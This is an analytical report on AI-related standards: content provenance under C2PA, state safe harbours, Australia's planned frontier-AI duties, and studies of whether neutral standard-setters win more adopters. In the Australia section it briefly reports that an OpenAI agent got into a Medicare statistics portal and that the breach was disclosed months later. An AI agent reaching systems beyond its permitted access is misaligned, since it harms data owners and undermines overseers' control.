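The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a free specification for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded it in 2021. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony later joined its steering committee. The member companies pay for the work and provide most of the engineers.

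When a photographer takes a picture, a camera that supports the specification computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the image data. It adds facts such as the device and the time, then signs the record with a secret key. If the photographer crops the picture in software that also supports the specification, the software adds a signed record of the change. A reader's software can recompute the hash, check the signatures, and look up whether it trusts the signers. If somebody has altered the picture in another program, the hashes will not match.

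A picture's provenance record shows who signed the picture and what they declared about it, but does not prove that the picture is accurate. Screenshots do not carry the record over, and many websites discard it when they compress uploads. A picture without a record could be a forgery or an ordinary photo, so the system is useful only if the camera, the editing software and the website all support it.

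The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe leads to promote the C2PA specification, has more than 5,000 members, but a newspaper can join without signing any photographs. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, several of them owned by companies on C2PA's steering committee. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and only in the description. One test of one video cannot measure every platform's usual practice, but it comes much closer to measuring compliance than the membership count does.

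Support among camera makers is also partial. Leica sold the first camera with the feature in 2023, and Nikon and Sony have since added it to some professional models, while Google built it into its Pixel 10 phones. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign, as an authentic photograph, an image it had not captured. The revocation hurt adoption in the short run, though such a system is supposed to withdraw certificates that can't be trusted.

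Twitter (now X) helped Adobe start the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 but dropped out after Elon Musk bought the company. Platforms have had little commercial reason to show provenance records, because a label may annoy users and brings in no money. The law is now changing this. According to Mondaq, the EU's transparency duties for AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026, together with guidance and a code of practice. California will require large platforms to detect and display provenance records from 2027, if the records follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. From 2028 it will require camera and phone makers to offer the feature. Neither law requires C2PA, but it is the obvious candidate.

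### Laws that reward a standard

Texas has the clearest safe harbour in force for firms that follow an AI standard. Its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, bans a short list of uses, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework, which would presumably include ISO/IEC 42001.

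The defence is unlikely to persuade many companies to adopt a framework by itself. The penalty for a violation that a company cannot fix is at most $200,000, so if a company thinks it has a 1% chance each year of one such penalty, the defence is worth at most $2,000 a year to it. Kilian and colleagues' interviewees, who were in Europe and under a stricter law, expected compliance to cost at least 50 times as much. The defence is worth more to a company that might face hundreds of violations at once, and it costs nothing extra for one that already follows NIST's framework for other reasons.

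Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a legal defence and a presumption of reasonable care to firms that followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. But the legislature postponed the Act in 2025 before it took effect, so it could not protect any firm before mid-2026. Ohio has offered a similar defence in cybersecurity since 2018.

Other states cite standards without offering legal protection to companies that follow them. Montana requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk policy that considers NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar document. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most capable models to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A developer could comply by describing a loose use of a standard, so these laws will probably lead more companies to mention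 NIST's framework than to follow it closely.

### Governments that write their own

Australia has decided to write its own rules for the most capable models. Until 2026 it relied on a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and non-binding guidance from its National AI Centre, according to Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future*. In a speech on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national "Australian Standards for AI", which a new Office of AI would design in consultation with industry and trading partners. Unlike ISO standards, these will be law. AI companies can comment on them but have no seat on a drafting committee.

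A security breach then made the plan more urgent. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

On 10 November the government set out six duties for "frontier AI" companies that want to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman lists them:

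- keep security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety frameworks;
- respond as standards and rules change.

Several of these resemble what the large developers already promise in their own frameworks, except that a regulator could punish a company that broke its promise. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the OpenAI incident, including one to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

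Officials said the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This would prevent developers from choosing their own auditors, but the institute may not have enough staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people with the necessary skills were in the plan. The society has an interest in a larger and better-qualified profession, but the shortage of testers elsewhere suggests that its question is fair.

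A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations in its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. One is to give evaluators "employee-like access" inside the developers. Companies that train models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's mandatory incident disclosures to penalise it, although they could still investigate independently. Companies would then have less reason to delay reporting incidents as OpenAI did.

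Australia's planned AI safety rules are not yet law. In November, ministers were still writing the legislation (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*), and they had not defined a frontier company or a reportable incident, or set the size of the penalties. Australia is also a small market, so a developer that dislikes the final rules could withhold its best model there. Copying existing international tests would make this less likely, because the developer could reuse its results.

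Britain has also written its own, much milder document, the AI Risk Management Toolkit. According to Mondaq, it covers nine categories of risk and helps public bodies design, buy and run AI systems. It creates no new legal duties, but if ministries start putting its questions in their tenders, suppliers will have to answer them.

The table gives the best number for each sector. Only the *Washington Post*'s test of a single video looks at what companies actually did.

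| Sector | Who wrote the standard | Main reason for adoption | Best available number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care (US) | CHAI, whose members include Google and Microsoft, with the Joint Commission | Reassurance for hospital managers from a body they already deal with | About 6,000 US hospitals could apply for the certificate; there is no reliable count of holders |
| Banking | US: the Cyber Risk Institute, building on NIST. Singapore: the regulator, with banks and technology companies | Supervisors' expectations | More than 100 institutions helped to write the US framework; the number using it is unknown |
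| Business software | National delegations and company experts in ISO and IEC | Questions from large customers | About 350 to 500 certificates worldwide in 2026, by vendors' estimates |
| Images and video | C2PA, a consortium of technology and media companies | Reputation so far, and increasingly the law | More than 5,000 members of the supporting initiative; one platform in eight disclosed a test video's origin |
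| US states with a defence in law | Mostly NIST, also ISO and IEC | Protection from penalties, probably a weak motive | No count of firms that have relied on the defence |
| Frontier AI in Australia | The government | Legal duty, once Parliament passes the law | None yet, because the rules are not in force |

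## Whether perceived neutrality increases uptake

Hospitals, banks and software firms adopt AI standards largely because an accreditor, a supervisor or a customer expects it. They may also care who they think controls the standard, as organisations that host shared technology often claim. The PyTorch Foundation, which looks after open-source AI software, tells prospective projects that its neutral governance reduces vendor bias and encourages adoption. This claim is partly promotional, since the foundation is recruiting projects.

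If perceived neutrality increases uptake, then when two standards have the same content, cost and legal reward, more firms or regulators will adopt the one they believe no supplier controls. Unless those factors are equal, almost any count of adopters would seem to support the claim. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, has many more users than a start-up's home-made checklist, but it also has auditors, training courses and customers who ask for it.

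A researcher could test the claim that perceived neutrality increases uptake by sending the same standard for chatbot testing to 1,000 purchasing managers. Half would read that a committee of 30 countries wrote it, and half that a large model developer did. If about 30% of each group said they would require it from suppliers, the claim would fail for those managers. With 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to six percentage points, so the test would miss a small effect. It would also measure intentions rather than adoption, which can cost a firm hundreds of thousands of euros.

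Kilian and colleagues' interviews cannot show whether perceived neutrality increases uptake, because the European firms they spoke to had no alternative standard with the same legal effect. Studies of standards bodies, AI software and environmental labels each test part of the claim.

### Choosing who approves a standard

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, give a reason adopters might care which organisation is behind a standard. In their model, a company that wants others to adopt its idea looks for a certifier, such as a standards body, to convince them that the idea is good. According to the working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the company and how much they care about quality for users.

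Suppose a new AI testing standard is equally likely to be good or bad. Adopting it is worth 10 to a firm if it is good and −10 if it is bad, because the firm would then rely on tests that miss serious faults. The firm cannot tell which it is, so the expected value of adopting the standard is zero before anyone approves it.

In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed standards, half are good and worth 10 each to a firm, and half are bad and worth −10. A lenient standards body approves all 50 good standards and 40 of the bad ones, so a standard it approves is worth an average of (50 × 10 − 40 × 10) / 90, or about 1.1. A strict body approves 45 good standards and 10 bad ones, so a standard it approves is worth about 6.4. If adoption costs 4, a firm gains 2.4 on average from the strict body's standard and loses 2.9 on the lenient body's, so it adopts only the strict body's.

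Suppose a large customer whose business is worth 5 to the firm insists on the lenient body's standard. The firm now gains 2.1 by adopting it, although it thinks no better of the lenient body than before. About 44% of the standards that reach firms this way are bad, compared with 18% of those from the strict body.

The customer's demand also affects where companies take their proposals. A company that does not know whether its proposal is good has a 90% chance of approval from the lenient body and a 55% chance from the strict one. Without the large customer, firms ignore the lenient body's approval, so the company has to go to the strict body. The customer's demand lets it go to the lenient body and still win adopters.

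Perceived neutrality matters in this model because it affects what a firm believes about those approval rates. A firm that mistakes the lenient body for a strict one will adopt its standard and lose 2.9 on average. But a firm whose engineers can judge the standard themselves learns nothing from the approval, so it has no reason to care who gave it. Perceived neutrality should therefore affect uptake most among firms without such engineers. A body run by suppliers could also achieve as much uptake as a neutral one if it had a record of rejecting poor proposals.

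*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models a user's benefit from adopting a standard as U = a + b + c, where a is the standard's known strength compared with its rivals, b is a quality that nobody knows at first, and c is the value of any concession by the sponsor (the company behind the standard), such as a promise to license patents for free. The sponsor picks a standards body and a concession. The body then learns b and approves the standard if U + απ is at least zero, where π is the sponsor's profit and α is the weight the body gives to it. Users adopt an approved standard if they expect U to be at least zero.

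For example, suppose b is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10, and the sponsor gains 10 from adoption, minus the concession. The table shows the body most favorable to the sponsor whose approval would still persuade users.

| Known strength (a) | Concession (c) | Body's weight on the sponsor's profit (α) | Chance of approval | Sponsor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 8 |
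| −6 | 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 4 |
| −6 | 2 | 0.75 | 60% | 4.8 |

In the first row, the body approves any standard with b of −6 or more, so the average b among approved standards is 2, which exactly offsets the known weakness. A sponsor with a weaker standard has to find a less sympathetic body, as in the second row, or make a concession, as in the third.

This makes the claim hard to test with adoption figures. Users adopt every approved standard in the table, both the strong one from a friendly body and the weak one from a strict body, so a researcher who only counted adoptions would conclude that the choice of body made no difference. Yet without a concession, nobody would have adopted the weak standard if the friendly body had approved it instead.

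### What studies of standards bodies measure

Chiao and colleagues tested the model against the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies, most of them in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from zero to four, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only companies as members, approving standards by majority vote, and being founded after 1995. A second score measured what the body demanded of sponsors, such as commitments to license patents or to accept its rulings in disputes.

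Friendlier bodies tended to demand less, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores. Bodies that required free patent licences averaged 0.6 points for friendliness, and the rest averaged 1.6. The comparison for dispute rules is less reliable, because only about five bodies (9%) had them.

These results fit the model, but they describe the bodies' rules, not how many firms used their standards. Chiao and colleagues could study only bodies that still existed, so the sample would leave out any that collapsed because nobody trusted them. They mention a common perception that traditional standards bodies give a better "stamp of approval" than sponsor-dominated groups, but did not measure it. Their scoring would also need changes before anyone used it for AI, since every organisation founded specifically to write AI standards would get a point for being new.

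The link between friendliness and concessions was stronger in fields where many standards bodies compete. An AI developer that wants a voluntary benchmark can choose among several consortia or found another, but one seeking a standard that gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act has to work through CEN and CENELEC.

Rysman and Simcoe, in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, come closer to measuring uptake. They collected 724 US patents that companies had disclosed to the standards bodies ANSI, IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) because the patents might cover part of a proposed standard. They counted how often later patents cited these ones, as a sign of how important the technology had become.

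Before disclosure, these patents already received about twice as many citations as the average patent. After disclosure, the rate rose by another 19% to 47%. If the average patent gets one citation a year, one of these gets about two before disclosure and 2.4 to 2.9 after it. So more than half of the final difference existed before the standards body had done anything visible, because standards bodies, or the companies that bring them technology, are good at choosing important patents.

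The later increase suggests that a standards body's involvement also helps, but Rysman and Simcoe caution that the involvement may not be the cause, because a company may disclose a patent just as its technology is becoming popular. Rysman and Simcoe also could not link each disclosure to a finished standard, so some of the patents belong to proposals that failed.

The larger problem for the neutrality claim is that all four bodies are formal, respected institutions. With no company-run bodies for comparison, the study cannot separate the effect of neutrality from the effect of having any standard. These neutral committees also often approved text that relied on one company's patented technology.

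### PyTorch after Meta

Meta created PyTorch, free software for building and training neural networks. In September 2022 it announced that it would hand PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The first board had representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). The licence already let anyone use and modify the code, so the move mainly changed who could decide PyTorch's future.

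Who controls a piece of software can matter a great deal to a company that builds on it. Suppose a chip maker spends €6 million making its chips work with PyTorch and expects €10 million in extra sales, which would disappear if Meta later dropped support for those chips. The investment makes sense only if the chip maker puts the chance of this below 40%. Economists call the chip maker's worry a "hold-up" problem. An app developer who spends the same amount has little reason to worry about who is in charge, because it can keep using the code it has and might still earn €8 million after a disagreement with Meta.

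Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, tested this idea using records of 4,138 people who contributed code to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. They identified contributors' employers from email addresses and online profiles, then compared how likely people were to contribute in a given month. The percentages below are calculated from their regression results. "Before" ends in March 2022, because a few companies heard about the plan that spring, and "after" begins in October 2022.

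| Contributors' employer | Contributed in a given month, before | Contributed in a given month, after |
|---|---|---|
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 10.7% |

Yue and Nagle report increases in contributions of 25.7% for outside companies and 47.1% for chip makers, but they divide by the level after the move. Measured from the level before it, the increases are about 35% and just over 100%. In the period after the move, the rise was statistically significant for chip makers but not for outside companies as a group. Cloud providers and app developers did not contribute more, which is what the hold-up theory predicts.

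OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the move, which could have made chip makers more interested in AI software generally. Yue and Nagle therefore looked at TensorFlow, a competing framework that Google controlled throughout. Chip makers' contributions to TensorFlow did not rise relative to other companies' contributions, so growing interest in AI is an unlikely explanation.

Board seats do not seem to explain the increase either. It came from chip makers without seats on the first board, while contributions from Nvidia and AMD, which had seats, fell. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia had little to fear from Meta because the popularity of its chips already gave it so much influence. That explanation is speculative, but it fits the idea that the companies that had been most exposed to Meta's decisions gained the most.

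Meta's participation rose in the six months before the announcement and then dropped. Total participation grew very little. Meta's employees had made about 71% of all code changes and outside companies about 18%, so a 9% drop in Meta's changes would cancel out a 35% rise in changes from outside companies. A company that hands over an AI safety standard may likewise lose interest in maintaining it, and without maintenance the standard would soon go out of date.

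The foundation also left Meta with daily control of PyTorch. The original maintainers kept the technical leadership, and as late as July 2024 only Meta employees could give final approval to a change. Chip makers still invested more after the formal change in governance. They may have thought the board would protect them in a serious dispute, or believed the project was more independent than it was.

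This is the most relevant study because it concerns AI technology and a change of control in which the content and licence stayed nearly the same. But it measures contributions, not use. It also covers a single event that affected every PyTorch contributor at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Nagle's research lab receives money from GitHub and from the Linux Foundation, which took over PyTorch. Yue and Nagle say neither had a role in the study, and their finding of a very small net gain does little to promote the foundation.

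Among AI safety standards, the closest equivalent of a chip maker might be a company that writes testing software for one standard, since it would lose its investment if a competitor controlled the standard and rewrote it. A retailer that follows the standard for its own chatbot is more like PyTorch's app developers, and might care much less about who controls it.

### The sponsor's name on a label

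Shoppers who want less environmentally damaging products usually cannot check the maker's claims, so they rely on labels. *Third-Party Certification, Sponsorship and Consumers' Ecolabel Use* (Darnall, Ji and Vázquez-Brust, 2016) used a survey of 1,278 British consumers to see whether trust in a label's sponsor affects its use. The survey covered five labels sponsored by government, environmental groups or business associations. Respondents reported which labels they used, which they intended to use, and whom they trusted to provide environmental information.

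People who trusted government or environmental groups were more likely to use those organisations' labels, and it made little difference to them whether an outside auditor certified the product. People who distrusted business were put off by labels sponsored by business associations, unless an independent auditor did the checking. If AI buyers behave the same way, a developer could make up for its control of a standard by letting outsiders check compliance. But buyers would have to believe the auditors were independent, which is harder when the developer chooses and pays them.

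This comparison has limits. The survey covered internet users, and their answers may not match what they buy. People who distrust business may also differ from others in ways that affect their shopping, such as income or political views. Most importantly, consumers who prefer a government label only pay a little more for washing powder, while the manufacturer has to change the powder to comply with the label.

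Suppose a weak standard costs an AI supplier 3 to meet and a strict one costs 6. If customers cannot tell them apart and either brings in 5 of extra business, the supplier will choose the weak one. If customers trust only the strict one and it brings in 10, the supplier gains 4 by meeting it, while the weak one brings in nothing. Buyers' trust can therefore change which standard suppliers adopt, but only if it affects what buyers purchase.

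The labels also differ in content, so shoppers may be responding to stricter rules rather than the sponsor. According to LSE Business Review (2018), government sponsors are more likely than industry ones to require environmental assessments and outside audits. Independent sponsors set stricter rules than governments on monitoring and correcting faults. *Institutional Design of Ecolabels* (2020) argues that people know little about such rules and judge their strength by who the sponsor is. If so, preferring a neutral sponsor can be a sensible guess about content. That preference would shrink once people could compare the rules themselves, as the equal-content condition assumes.

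### Standards that spread under one company

PyTorch is also one of the best counterexamples, because it became popular while Meta still controlled it. ITPro's *Meta passes PyTorch ownership to Linux Foundation* reported in 2022 that more than 18,000 organisations had used it since its launch. Yue and Nagle attribute its success against TensorFlow to ease of use and the other software built around it. TensorFlow belonged to Google, so neither leading framework was neutral, and researchers who wanted neutral governance would have had to give up a lot of convenience.

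The Model Context Protocol attracted large cloud providers and competing model developers before Anthropic donated it. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, is still proprietary, and Nvidia leads the market for the chips that train AI models. Outside AI, Chiao and colleagues cite Microsoft's operating system as an example of a standard that emerged without a standards body, because customers gravitated to one product. Yue and Nagle describe how router manufacturers followed Intel when it established its Centrino brand of Wi-Fi.

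Vendor control does not stop a standard from spreading if it is useful enough. But these examples are all successes, so they cannot show how many vendor-led standards failed because competitors distrusted them, or how much faster the successful ones might have grown under neutral control.

The vendor-led successes also involve technical formats or software, which people can try out. A developer learns within a day whether PyTorch works for a project. A hospital that adopts an AI safety standard may wait years for evidence that the standard prevented any harm, so it has more reason to rely on the reputation of whoever wrote it. In that respect, the claim that neutrality increases uptake is less weakened by these successes for safety standards than for software.

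An open licence may also give users some of the protection that neutral governance does. If Meta had taken PyTorch in a direction its users disliked, they could have copied the code and continued without Meta. A company's testing standard offers the same protection if anyone may copy and adapt it, but much less if only the company's own programme can issue valid certificates.

### Other explanations for uptake

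Network effects can outweigh trust. Suppose a standard costs 8 to adopt and is worth 3 to a firm, plus 0.1 for every firm that already uses it. If a cloud provider's standard starts with 60 of its customers, it is worth 9 to the next firm, which adopts it. If a neutral committee's standard starts with 40 firms, it is worth 7 to the next firm, or 7.5 if perceived neutrality adds 0.5, so adoption stalls. An observer comparing final adoption might conclude that firms prefer vendor-controlled standards, although every firm in the example would slightly prefer the neutral one if both had the same number of users.

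Large buyers have the same effect as the customer in the certifier example. A bank that names ISO/IEC 42001 in its tenders creates demand for the standard whatever its suppliers think of the committee. But the bank may have chosen the standard because it trusted ISO, so neutrality could still have some effect through the bank's decision. Interviews with a bank's purchasing staff might show whether they compared the organizations behind different standards or just picked the best-known name.

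Legal rewards also make it hard to tell whether perceived neutrality increases uptake. If thousands of European firms adopt EN 18286 over the next few years, they could be doing so only for the presumption of conformity.

Companies also tend to hand over projects to foundations after the projects have already succeeded. According to PyTorch's own account of the move, AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Nvidia and others had already invested significantly in the project. In OpenInfra's *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, an incoming leader of the PyTorch Foundation lists rapid adoption and growing dependence among the conditions that make stewardship necessary, so on this account a project becomes popular before it moves to a foundation.

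Suppose companies run 100 software projects, of which 20 succeed, and then donate ten of the successful ones and one failure to foundations. About 91% of the donated projects are successes, compared with 11% of the 89 that the companies kept. The foundations appear to have greatly improved the projects' chances, although in this example they had no effect. A fair test would compare donated projects with similar ones that were growing at the same speed when their owners decided to keep them.

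Foundations offer projects more than neutrality. The PyTorch Foundation also promises visibility and funding opportunities, and the Linux Foundation helps with marketing and conferences. If a project gained users after joining, it would be hard to tell how much of the gain came from its new board and how much from other benefits, such as a well-run conference.

One careful study of one project gives moderate support to the narrow claim that neutral control encourages companies to invest in a technology when they would lose a lot if its owner changed course. There is only weak support for the broader claim that firms in general are more likely to adopt an AI safety standard because they think no supplier controls it. The certifier model and the ecolabel survey make such an effect plausible among buyers who cannot judge a standard themselves. But customers' demands, legal rewards and the number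 of existing users can each outweigh perceived neutrality, and none of the studies measured firms' adoption of an AI safety standard while holding these factors constant.

### Regulators

Regulators have different reasons for accepting a standard. They do not lose an investment if a supplier rewrites it, and they often have staff or advisers who can examine its content. They must also defend their choice in public, so a standard that looks like one company's product can embarrass them even if the text is good.

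The clearest case of a standard being refused for its content is the European Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, although campaigners had also complained about Microsoft's role in writing it. That decision had a definite legal effect. The clearest objection to authors came from US health officials, who distrusted the large companies in the Coalition for Health AI, but the Joint Commission still launched a certificate based on the guidance it had written with the coalition.

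Officials' stated objections to a standard are not always their real ones. A regulator that distrusts the people who wrote a standard may criticise its definitions instead, since a technical objection is easier to defend and offends fewer people. An official who dislikes regulation of any kind may complain about who wrote the standard. The drafts and correspondence behind a decision would help to identify the real reason, but outsiders rarely see them.

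Governments have also accepted documents that the regulated industry helped to write, such as the US Treasury's AI framework for banks, ISO/IEC 42001 in Colorado's AI law, and companies' internal standards under the White House accord. These decisions suggest that governments do not consistently avoid documents that industry controls. Bank supervisors may care less about supplier control because banks use AI more than they sell it.

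Many legal rules favour recognised standards bodies, including rules in the AI Act, California's law on labelling AI-generated images and the WTO agreement. These rules give formal bodies a large advantage, but the advantage depends on legal status, which an official can check without judging whether a supplier controls the result. The rules also break the condition of equal legal reward, because they favour formal bodies over others.

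Researchers could run a better test by collecting every AI rule that cites a standard, or whose drafters considered one and rejected it, across perhaps 30 countries. They could record who wrote each standard, how strict it was, and whether a recognised body had adopted it. Comparing standards of similar strictness from bodies with the same legal status would come closest to isolating the effect of beliefs about supplier control. There may still be too few decisions for a firm answer, because governments tend to cite the same few documents.

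The evidence that perceived neutrality increases uptake is weaker for regulators than for firms. Regulators favour recognised standards bodies, but mostly because the law requires them to. People express suspicion about who wrote a standard in political arguments about AI, but none of these cases is a good example of a regulator that accepted a standard's content but rejected the standard only because it thought a supplier controlled it.
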